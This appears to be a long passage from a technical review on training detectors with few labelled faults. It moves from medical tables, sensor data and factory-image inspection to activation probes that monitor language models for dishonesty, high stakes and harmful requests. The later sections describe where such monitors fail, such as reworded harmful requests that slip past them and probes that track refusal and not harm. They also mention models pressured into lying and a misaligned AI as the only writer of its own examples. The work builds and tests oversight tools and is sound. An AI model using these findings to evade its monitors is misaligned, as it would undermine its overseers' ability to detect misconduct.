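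The other 79 tables had yes-or-no outcomes, as monitors do. The seven methods, which included logistic regression, two kinds of additive model and two kinds of decision tree, had no stable ranking on these tables. Grouping the tables by properties such as the number of cases or the balance between positives and negatives did not reveal a ranking either, and models trained to predict the better of two methods were unreliable. A builder therefore can't look up the best readable method for a table with ten positives, and ten positives are too few for cross-validation to identify it. The builder might reasonably choose the model that a specialist can correct most easily.

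The benchmark may also make the task look easier than it is. It excludes columns with more than 30% of values missing, then every remaining row with a missing value. In hospital records, a test result is often missing because a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so its absence can help predict the outcome.

### Rules learned from a flexible model's labels

Logistic regression needs relatively few cases, but accurate trees and rules tend to require a large dataset. To address this, Arzamasov and colleagues tested training a small tree or rule list on artificial cases labelled by a flexible model. A generator, which is a program fitted to the real cases, produces the artificial ones.

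For trees, Arzamasov and colleagues usually generated enough cases to bring the total to 100,000. A tree with eight leaves grown on 100 real cases averages about 12 cases per leaf, so replacing one case can easily change a condition. With 100,000 cases, it averages 12,500 per leaf, which makes the final tree much less sensitive to chance, provided that the teacher is too.

The choice of generator matters a lot. A generator that draws each column separately can produce a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms, and the tree may use some of its eight leaves on patients who can't exist. With a better generator, which places artificial cases close to real ones, the small models' accuracy moved 20% to 60% closer to the flexible model's. For trees trained on 400 cases, with a random forest as teacher and size chosen by cross-validation, the method improved accuracy in 479 of 750 runs, made no difference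 in 64 and reduced it in 207. The average gain is real, but a builder with one small dataset has more than a one-in-four chance of ending up with a worse tree.

Rules tended to be more accurate still when they were learned from real cases that the flexible model had labelled, rather than from artificial ones, even though there were fewer real cases. This suits builders of monitors, who often have ten labelled positives and many thousands of unlabelled cases.

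The extra cases contain no new information about what makes a case positive. If a random forest has learned from ten broken machines that the colour of the casing predicts failure, it will label thousands of machines by colour, and the rule learner will learn the same mistake from those labels. However, an engineer can see colour in the finished rules and remove it. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another doesn't apply here, because the rules make the predictions in place of the flexible model.

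### Counting failure episodes in sensor data

A sensor produces a reading every few seconds or minutes, so a single breakdown can supply hundreds of positive readings. For this reason, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted failure episodes instead of individual readings in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*. They used two datasets. PSM has 25 measurements from a cluster of servers and covers 72 episodes, and SWaT has 50 measurements from a water treatment plant and covers 35. Their supervised detector, STAND, is a recurrent network, which reads the measurements in order and keeps a running memory of them. It has about 40,000 parameters, while CATCH, a competitor that learns from normal data alone, has about 90 million.

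Zhong and colleagues trained the supervised detectors on 1, 3, 5 and up to 15 episodes. The detectors failed with one or three episodes. STAND overtook the deep networks that use no fault labels somewhere between five and seven. These results are measured by CCE, which is higher when scores are confident and consistent. On PSM, STAND's CCE rose from −0.8 with one episode to 8.0 with seven and 15.4 with the largest numbers of episodes. On SWaT, it rose from −1.8 to 16.7 and then 30.6.

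CCE is an unusual choice, and some of the same researchers developed it. A monitor can give confident scores and still rank faulty readings below healthy ones. The AUCs suggest that labels start to help later. In the next table, STAND trained on the first part of the PSM series, and each detector scored the rest. PCA (principal component analysis), a classical method, finds combinations of measurements that usually vary together and flags readings that depart from them. Neither PCA nor CATCH used fault labels.

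| Episodes in STAND's training data | PCA | CATCH | STAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 43 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Even with 12 episodes containing about 1,170 faulty readings, STAND did not beat PCA, though it did beat the much larger CATCH. It did better than PCA with 23 episodes but worse with 43. The test periods differ between rows, so the extra training episodes may not have caused the decline. But a factory can't rely on five to seven episodes being enough, especially if it already has a simple detector like PCA. In the simulation by Wheat and colleagues, supervised methods needed 30 to 50 faults to perform best.

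A more direct test of the value of labels used the same recurrent network in two ways. One version learned to reproduce the sensor readings, so a large error counted as a sign of a fault. The other learned from labelled faults. The average AUC across five datasets was 0.61 for the first version and 0.81 for the second. This is good evidence that labels help when the network stays the same, though both versions had the full training period, which contained 21 episodes in SWaT and 43 in PSM.

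Zhong and colleagues argue that such labels cost almost nothing, because companies already keep logs of emergency shutdowns, investigations and repairs. These logs mostly contain severe and familiar failures. In the SWaT test data, the water level in a tank dropped sharply in a way not seen during training, and STAND's score stayed near zero. The unsupervised detectors they plotted also missed the drop, so learning only from normal data does not guarantee that a detector will catch a new fault.

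STAND's standard version scores each moment using measurements from both before and after it. This works for reviewing old records but not for live alarms, because the later measurements don't exist yet. A version that uses only earlier measurements had nearly the same average AUC, 0.81, but was worse at marking where an episode began and ended.

### Comparing a part with stored normal patches

In a photograph of a factory part, the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, unlike a single value in a table or sensor reading. PatchCore, a widely used detector for such photographs, gets more meaningful inputs from a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images. The network produces a list of numbers, called features, for each small patch of a photograph. PatchCore runs the network on photographs of normal parts and stores a representative selection of these lists in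 a memory bank.

To inspect a new part, PatchCore passes its photograph through the same network and compares each patch with the memory bank. If fᵢ contains the features of patch i, and M is the memory bank, the patch's score is its distance to the nearest stored patch:

dᵢ = min ‖fᵢ − m‖, taken over all m in M.

The part's score depends mainly on its most unusual patch. In the simplest version, the score is the largest dᵢ. Mapping the patch scores back onto the photograph and smoothing them gives a heat map.

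Suppose each patch has only two features and the memory bank contains (1, 2) and (4, 0). A new patch with features (1.5, 2) is 0.5 away from the first stored patch, so it looks normal. A new patch with features (4, 4) is 3.6 away from the first stored patch and 4 from the second, so its score is 3.6. If the part has only these two new patches, the part's score is also 3.6.

AnomalyDINO follows the same approach, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Abdali, Boguslawski and colleagues note in *Anomalous Samples for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) that it is competitive even with a single normal photograph. A few photographs can be enough because each one contains many patches. If each photograph has 1,000 patches, photographs of five normal parts provide 5,000 examples of normal surface. These examples are not independent, but a new part of the same design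 mostly repeats the same surfaces.

### Results with one to fifty parts

*Embedding Predictive Adaptation and Refinement for Multi-Modal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Bang and Kim, 2026) tests memory banks on ten kinds of product, using a colour photograph and a 3D scan of each part. The table gives average AUCs for M3DM, an earlier method that keeps its pretrained networks fixed, and for EPAR, the paper's own method.

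| Normal parts per product | M3DM | EPAR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.822 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| 50 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| All (about 270) | 0.945 | 0.984 |

Neither method needed real defects for training. EPAR first adapts its networks to the product by hiding regions of normal parts and training the networks to predict the features of those regions. With all the normal parts, this adaptation raised EPAR's AUC from 0.81 to 0.98. M3DM reached 0.945 without it, so a pretrained representation can also give good results without this adaptation. Cho and colleagues always used the first five, ten or fifty parts in each training set, so their results don't show how much performance depends on which parts a factory photographs.

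Abdali and colleagues asked whether a factory that can label only one photograph should choose one of a normal part or a defective part. A defective part also has normal areas, so someone can outline the defect and store the patches inside and outside it in separate memory banks. A new patch then gets a higher anomaly score if it resembles the stored defect. On VisA, which covers 12 kinds of product, a defective example gave an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a normal one.

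Two circuit boards account for about 90% of this gain. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.91 on one and from 0.50 to 0.75 on the other. The average gain on the other ten products was only 0.007, and three of them did worse with the defective example. A single known defect can help a lot if it is hard to distinguish from a normal surface and later defects look like it, but it helps much less if later defects take many forms.

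Higher-resolution images can also help, without any new labels. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, from Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, tested detectors at several image sizes. With its threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts, PatchCore passed 41% of good parts at 256 × 256 pixels and 60% at 512 × 512. Three of the other seven detectors passed fewer good parts at the larger size, so the benefit depends on the method.

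### What an inspector can check

When PatchCore flags a part, the heat map shows where the unusual patch is, and the factory can display that patch next to the most similar normal one in the memory bank. An inspector can then judge whether the difference is a crack, dust or a harmless variation that the stored photographs lack. If it is harmless, the factory can add the patch to the memory bank, which prevents the same false alarm in future without any retraining. However, a real defect that resembles the new patch will also become harder to detect.

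This heat map is more trustworthy than the attribution maps that Rudin criticises, which are attempts to explain a network's answer after the fact, because PatchCore computes its score from the distances shown on the map. But an inspector can't see what the features measure. Two patches that look identical to a person may have very different features, and the map doesn't show why. The inspector also can't tell from the memory bank whether the pretrained network misses some kind of defect.

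A missed defect is harder to notice. Abdali and colleagues show a dented circuit board whose features differ little from those of a normal board, so comparing it with a normal example didn't reveal the dent. The board would pass with an unremarkable heat map, and nobody would have a reason to look at it.

Heat maps can also highlight normal areas, because they start from one score per patch and fill in the pixels between. To correct this, EPAR trains a second network on artificial defects and multiplies each distance by a factor between 0.37 and 2.7. The corrected maps locate defects somewhat more precisely, but the nearest normal patch no longer fully explains the score, and an inspector would also have to trust a second network that nobody can interpret.

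### When a pretrained representation helps

Simple models do well on patient records partly because people have already chosen informative columns. Photographs have no such columns, and a points score based on the brightness of individual pixels would be useless. A pretrained network provides better inputs, and even a simple distance calculation on them can do well without any labelled defects.

Baitieva and colleagues compared PatchCore with two detectors that learn from defective parts as well as defect-free ones. For each dataset, the table gives the AUC of the better of those two detectors.

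| Dataset | Defective images used for training | Better supervised detector | PatchCore, no defective images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIADUCT (12 products) | 20 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| SensumSODF (pills) | 50 | 0.878 | 0.932 |
| VAD (one product) | 1,000 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Even 1,000 defective images gave the supervised detectors a lead of only 0.01. These results show that a builder with 20 or 50 defective images can do better by leaving them out of training and keeping them for testing. Labelled defects may still be useful in training, since the detectors used different pretrained networks and Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the artificial defects in some supervised methods are unrealistic.

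The advantage depends on the pretraining data. A network trained on ordinary photographs produces useful features for photographs of metal parts because the two share similar edges and textures. A general network may have learned much less about the vibrations of a particular pump. On tables, where the columns are already informative, pretraining gave only modest gains in Ebrahim's main scenarios, mostly in the smallest samples.

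The defect also has to make some patch look unusual. The space left by a missing screw may look exactly like bare metal elsewhere on a normal part, so it closely matches a stored patch. Baitieva and colleagues call such faults logical defects because detecting them requires knowing what should be in a given place. On LOCO, a dataset that includes missing and wrongly placed components, PatchCore's AUC was 0.84. A written checklist that included "four screws present" would catch the missing screw every time if a person or another program could count the screws reliably.

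Finally, the new photographs must resemble the stored ones in lighting and camera angle. A memory bank measures any difference from the stored photographs, so a new lamp can make every part look defective. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and similar changes to images from three datasets, PatchCore's average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and the other seven detectors fell to between 0.49 and 0.65. On photographs of engine blades taken under conditions that had actually changed, PatchCore fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

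### Labels, defect types and thresholds in benchmarks

Most image benchmarks assume that every training part labeled normal is normal. Human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain defects, according to research that Baitieva and colleagues cite, so a factory's training set may contain defects. PatchCore compares new images with stored features from its training images, so a stored scratch makes similar scratches look normal. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4% of the normal training images with defective ones, PatchCore's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.87, and at 16% it fell to 0.85. Another detector, SimpleNet, fell from 0.80 to 0.69. PatchCore therefore tolerates some wrong labels, but other detectors may not.

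Benchmarks also contain a limited range of defects. Researchers often create defects by damaging good parts in a laboratory, and most recent datasets have only four or five types, while a real production line can have more than 20. On MVTec AD, a popular laboratory dataset, the best detectors have AUCs above 0.999. One of them, GLASS, had an AUC of 0.79 on VAD, a dataset from a real production line. The older PatchCore had 0.88 on VAD. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes detectors that recognise known defects from those meant to find new ones. A benchmark that uses the same defect types in training and testing measures only how well a detector recognises known defects.

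Some published results also depend on information that a builder wouldn't have. Researchers often check a detector against the test set throughout training and report its best score. To measure how much it helps to know when to stop, Baitieva and colleagues set aside some of VAD's training data, including defective parts, to choose the stopping point. SimpleNet's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.83, but a builder without known defects couldn't have found that point. PatchCore avoids the problem because it keeps its pretrained network fixed and only fills a memory bank.

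Thresholds cause a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues calculated F1 scores by the common convention of choosing the best threshold for each detector after seeing the test labels. Baitieva and colleagues instead set each threshold so that the detector missed 2% of defective parts, which is closer to what a factory needs, and reported the share of good parts it passed. PatchCore passed 67% of good parts on BTAD, which contains three industrial products, but only 17% on VAD, despite its AUC of 0.88 there.

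Defects are also much more common in benchmarks than on many production lines. Among the 24 public datasets that Cheng and colleagues list, the lowest share of defective examples is about 5%. On the Bosch production line mentioned earlier, the share was 0.6%, so 10,000 parts would include 60 faulty ones. A detector that performed as PatchCore did on BTAD would catch about 59 of them and also flag about 3,250 good parts, leaving an inspector with about a third of the parts to check. With the VAD result, it would flag about 8,300 good parts and save very little work. Both estimates assume a threshold that misses exactly 2% of defects, and Baitieva and colleagues needed the labels of the test defects to find it. A builder with only ten known defects couldn't set that threshold, because missing one of them would mean missing 10%.

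## Experiments on language-model monitors trained with few labels

PatchCore inspects photographs using the features of a pretrained network. A probe inspects text in the same way, and the pretrained network is usually the language model that the builder wants to monitor. The model computes its activations anyway while it writes a reply, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token of text, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

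### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, so a 500-token email produces about 4 million activations at each layer. Most builders use a single layer, but nobody knows in advance which one is best. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31, while Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 of the same model for a different task.

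The builder then has to turn hundreds of lists into one, which is called pooling. The simplest methods average the lists over all tokens, take the largest value of each activation, or keep only the last token's list, since the last token can draw on everything before it. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and gives a text the score

Σ wₛ (v·aₛ), where wₛ = exp(q·aₛ) / Σₜ exp(q·aₜ)

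and aₛ contains the activations of token s. The weights in v measure how strongly each token suggests a positive, and those in q determine how much the token counts. In one request that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the request as low-stakes.

After pooling, each text has one list of activations, a. The linear probe applies the logistic regression described earlier to that list, starting from the sum

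s = θ·a + b.

Training looks for the weights θ and the constant b that minimise

½‖θ‖² + C Σ cᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)),

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. The sum is small when positives have high scores and negatives have low ones. The factor cᵢ stops the majority from dominating. Tyagi and Heimersheim set it so that both classes have the same total weight, which means that with ten positives and 340 negatives, each positive counts 34 times as much as a negative.

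The term ½‖θ‖² penalizes large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. Without the penalty, the problem has no useful solution, because with 350 texts and 8,192 activations per text, some choice of weights will almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random.

In the class-mean probe, if ā⁺ is the average list for the positives and ā⁻ the average for the negatives, the score is

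cos(a, ā⁺) − cos(a, ā⁻), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each text has only two activations, the positives average (3, 4) and the negatives average (4, 0). A new text with activations (1, 1) has cosines of 0.99 and 0.71, so its score is 0.28 and it looks positive. A text with activations (2, 0) has cosines of 0.6 and 1, so its score is −0.4.

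### Ten positives and 1,750 negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether someone building a monitor with one to ten positive examples should use all the available negatives or only as many as there are positives. One task was to detect spam in Enron emails using the activations of Gemma-2-9B and 1,750 negatives, and the other was to detect dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B with 340 negatives. The dishonesty task used MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model a factual question neutrally and then pressures it to answer falsely. For example, the second prompt might claim that the user's boss says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1905, and that a helpful assistant must agree.

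The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the AUC and the recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with balanced training. In the last row, the probes were trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
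| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped on the first two tasks. They are easy to collect, since a company has plenty of transcripts in which nothing went wrong. The figures are averages over the five probes with the highest AUCs, out of 13 designs, and someone building a monitor with ten positives wouldn't know which five those were.

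The tasks were also easier than they look. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe finds information the model already has, so they kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted. The same prompt would therefore have classified every remaining email correctly without a probe. The experiment shows how many positive examples a probe needs to find information that prompting would also reveal, but not that a probe can find anything prompting would miss.

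In the factory simulation by Wheat and colleagues, extra healthy parts hardly helped, which seems to contradict these results. The main reason is probably that the two studies started from different numbers of negatives. A simple relative of the class-mean probe uses the difference between the two averages, ā⁺ − ā⁻, as its weights. If each activation has variance σ² within each class, the variance of the error in each weight is

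σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With ten of each, this is 0.2σ². With ten positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.1006σ², about the same as with 20 positives and 20 negatives. So by this measure, extra negatives are worth at most a doubling of the positives, and most of that benefit comes from the first hundred or so. Wheat and colleagues started with about 1,000 healthy parts and went up to 10,000. With ten faults, that lowers the variance only from 0.101σ² to 0.1001σ².

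The number of inputs may also affect how many negatives are useful. Training on negatives lets a logistic regression learn which activations vary together in ordinary text and avoid relying on that variation. Ten factory measurements have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, while 8,192 activations have about 34 million. Several thousand more negatives could therefore help a probe even if they would no longer help a factory detector. Neither study tested this, since Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training with only one large number of negatives per task.

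The weaker results on text messages may have a related cause. The 1,750 negatives were all emails, so the probe learned what ordinary email looks like, which only partly helps it recognise ordinary text messages. If a monitor will run on several kinds of traffic, its builder should probably collect negatives from all of them.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the larger models usually needed fewer positives, though on text messages, probes on some smaller models did better than those on larger ones. If the trend continues, ten positives will train a better probe on the much larger models that companies use today.

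### Synthetic positives and synthetic training sets

A builder can also ask a language model to write more positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones with different structures. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best.

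Using synthetic emails to increase the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails. At twenty times, 95% of the positives are synthetic, so the class-mean probe's ā⁺ mostly reflects the spam GPT-4o-mini writes. That probe performed much worse, while probes based on sparse autoencoders kept improving. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to one another. A person can check for this with spam, but they point out that it would be much harder if a misaligned superintelligence were the only system able to write examples of its own misalignment.

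McKenzie and colleagues went further and trained probes without any real conversations. Their monitor is meant to detect high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's reply could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o first invented high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. Its first attempts relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so the researchers used a simple word-based classifier to remove messages in which such words made the stakes obvious.

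The probes were tested on six datasets of other conversations, most of them written by people, covering medicine, mental health, requests for harmful content and the use of software tools. Their average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Both missed too many cases to serve as the only monitor.

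Adding 32 real labeled conversations from the same source as the test data, 16 of them high-stakes, raised the probes' average AUC further, and with more of these conversations the probes overtook the best prompted model. The synthetic data still helped when there were 256 real conversations. A builder with ten real positives can therefore use them to correct a probe trained on synthetic data. When the training set was small, the simplest pooling, averaging over tokens, worked best, and attention probes needed more data to overtake it.

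GPT-4o labelled the test conversations too, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's labelling habits rather than what makes a conversation high-stakes. This is less worrying because people who labelled a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded any conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, and borderline cases would make the results worse. Some superficial cues survived the filtering. A probe rated a harmless message about a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency", and changed its rating when the word was removed.

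### Whether readable features save labels

A sparse autoencoder represents each input with a few active features, which might let a builder train a monitor with fewer labels. If one feature means "spam" and another means "threat", a monitor for either needs only one weight, and a handful of positive examples should be enough to identify the right feature. People could also read the resulting monitor. Sparse autoencoders are therefore the most direct test of whether a readable form can make up for missing labels.

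Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran that test on 113 datasets, for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and basketball players. They used 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. For each sparse-autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, a regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

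A study that tries many probes on 113 datasets will find some on which a sparse-autoencoder probe does best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two sets of methods, one with five ordinary methods and one that added sparse-autoencoder probes to those five. For each dataset, they chose from each set the method with the highest AUC on validation data, as someone building a monitor would, and then measured its AUC on the test set. If sparse-autoencoder probes reduce the number of labels needed, the larger set should have the higher test AUC when examples are scarce.

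Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes did not help at any sample size, or when Kantamneni and colleagues made one class rarer, even though the builder chose them on up to 40 of the datasets, where they had the best validation AUC. With very few examples, validation is so noisy that the builder could miss a method that really is better. But in a direct comparison, ordinary logistic regression had a higher average AUC than the sparse-autoencoder probes, both with scarce data and with wrong labels.

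The study's scarcity experiments reduced both classes together, and the share of positives never fell below 5%, so they did not cover ten positives with thousands of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim used sparse-autoencoder probes in that setting, but each probe had 1,024 features, too many for a person to grasp.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable result at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, a set of factual questions, and a set of film reviews. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features did better than linear probes on raw activations for harassment, violence and factual errors.

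The most important difference between the two studies is probably pooling. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues gave every probe only the last token. Tillman and Mossing gave their sparse-autoencoder probes each feature's highest value over the whole passage, but gave the raw-activation baselines only the last token. Moderation passages are often hundreds of tokens long. If the third sentence contains a threat, a feature for threats will have a high maximum, but the last token may retain little trace of the threat. Taking the maximum doesn't help with raw activations, because a high value in a single activation can come from almost anything.

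Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their datasets. Sparse-autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat raw probes on 2.2% of them. When the sparse-autoencoder probes could take the maximum over all tokens, this rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the raw probes included attention probes, which also use the whole text. Tillman and Mossing did not test attention probes, so much of the advantage they found may come from reading the whole passage. Their results on film reviews fit this explanation. The last token holds most of the information about whether a review is positive, and taking the maximum over all tokens made the sparse-autoencoder probes worse than raw ones when labels were few.

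The sparse autoencoder at OpenAI had about half a million features and extra training on chat conversations, which could also have contributed to the result. Four tasks are too few to show how often such probes do better. Still, on current evidence, a builder shouldn't expect sparse-autoencoder features to reduce the number of labels needed. An attention probe on raw activations is a better first choice if there are enough examples to train it, and an average over tokens is better if there aren't.

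Two later studies suggest that the problem lies in how sparse autoencoders learn their features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each of which was exactly a direction in the activations, as sparse autoencoders are designed to handle. The best sparse autoencoder's features detected the true features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regressions trained on labels. Sparse autoencoders tend to mix features that often occur together, so even a feature with a sensible description can be an imprecise detector.

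*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. When the researchers supplied the true directions, a standard method recovered the active features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from training. They also warn that a linear probe can fail when a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions. Better methods for learning features may therefore still reduce the number of labels needed.

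### What people can learn from the features

Readable features were more useful for finding out why a probe failed. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one of their probes to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when they translated the text into French. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't reveal this weakness. They had to try the phrase in other languages to see that the feature didn't respond to the French version at all.

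They also tried inspecting the features. For three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly, one language model described the eight most important features and another ranked them by relevance, so that the least relevant could be removed. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data, so irrelevant features were not the main problem, and the relevant ones did not transfer well either.

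The features also revealed faults in the datasets. One that responded to ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and most of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A vote among three language models later contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, the best single feature for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues then found both faults with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the texts to which it gave surprising or extreme scores. Goodfire judged its reward-hacking direction in much the same way. This method works even if no one can interpret a probe's weights. Sparse autoencoders are more convenient for it, because many of their features already have descriptions, and they can separate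 several influences that a linear probe combines into one score.

### Asking the model before reading it

A monitor needs fewer labels if the prompt specifies what the monitor should detect. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and asked for a yes or no answer. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of the last token, just before the model would have answered. The question causes the model to gather the information relevant to violence in those activations, so the probe has less to learn. Without the question, the activations would contain whatever helps the model continue the conversation.

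Adding the question was generally the best method when there were few labels, and its advantage over an ordinary probe was largest there. It also transferred well from English training data to other languages. In four such tests, it always matched or beat the ordinary probe, while sparse-autoencoder probes sometimes did worse. Combining the question with sparse-autoencoder features brought no substantial further gain.

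A builder with no labels can use the model's yes or no answer directly. Tillman and Mossing found this hard to beat with few labels, although every kind of probe could beat it with enough. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the question did not help, and tended to make the answers worse on moderation. They used a model that answered immediately, and suspect that one able to reason first would do better. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so a probe probably now needs more labels to beat the direct answer.

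McKenzie and colleagues found that probes needed real conversations from the test source before they could beat the best prompted model. The probes had been trained on synthetic messages, so they faced a larger change in data. The team also put more work into the questions, trying four wordings for each model and keeping the one that did best on labelled development data, so the prompted monitors used some labels too.

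Asking the model a question means running it again on the whole conversation, which takes far more compute than an ordinary probe. To reduce this, McKenzie and colleagues had a probe score every case and a language model review only those nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, then averaged the two scores for the reviewed cases. With an 8-billion-parameter model as the reviewer, sending it 40% of cases gave the same average AUC as sending it all of them. The middle of the ranking was a sensible place to look because half of the test cases were positive. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the cases in doubt would be near the very top.

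### Probes against plain text classifiers

If a probe is no better than a classifier that sees only the text, the activations have added nothing beyond the text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison for harmful requests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They trained 38 activation monitors on each of 15 open models, mostly with 100, 500 or 2,000 examples per class. They also trained two kinds of text classifier on the same examples. One weights words and pairs of words by how distinctive they are. The other uses a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a small pretrained network computes from a text.

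On requests from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998, even with 100 examples per class. Mishra and colleagues then tested the monitors on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some harmful requests used slang or gave a respectable reason, such as preventing fraud. Some harmless ones sounded alarming, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The next table gives results for monitors trained on 2,000 examples per class, except Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier. The activation monitors in the table read the last token of the request. The last column gives the share of harmful requests each monitor caught when it raised as many false alarms as the model's own refusals, which caught 32.1%.

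| Monitor | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean probe | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Words and word pairs | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, logistic regression | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The activation monitors were about as good as the sentence embeddings, and worse with fewer labels. At 500 examples per class, the best activation monitor had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression on sentence embeddings. The probes were clearly better only on harmful requests that came with a persuasive argument, where the linear probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the sentence embeddings. This advantage held for all 15 models but required 2,000 labels per class.

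The class-mean probe, a published monitor called Latent Guard, averages the cosine score described earlier over all layers. Its AUC rose only from 0.63 at 100 examples per class to 0.65 at 2,000. An average stabilizes after relatively few examples, whereas the linear probe can keep learning from more. When Mishra and colleagues trained the linear probe on Latent Guard's original 200 examples, its weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the class averages, with a cosine of 0.999. At 2,000 examples per class, the cosine had fallen to 0.32. With few labels, the choice between the two formulas therefore makes little difference to the probe's direction.

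Moving the class-mean probe a few tokens later, to just before the model starts its reply, improved it a lot, and it caught 44% of the harmful requests there. But Mishra and colleagues showed that it was mostly detecting whether the model was about to refuse. When two models responded differently to a request, each model's probe tended to match its own model's behavior. Such a probe can also catch requests that the model doesn't refuse outright, because it responds when the model hesitates and then gives a partial or evasive answer. It is much less useful for catching a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

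More labels made the linear probe worse at this position. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 percentage points more than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. The labels marked harm rather than refusal, so as their number grew, the probe tracked the decision to refuse less closely. A builder who saw only the first result might conclude that 100 labels per class were enough to detect harm, when the probe had found a good early sign of refusal.

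Thresholds also failed to transfer. When Mishra and colleagues set the linear probe's threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless requests, the probe flagged 35% of the reworded harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 did no better, at 37%. A builder can reduce this problem without new positives by setting the threshold on data that includes harmless cases that look suspicious.

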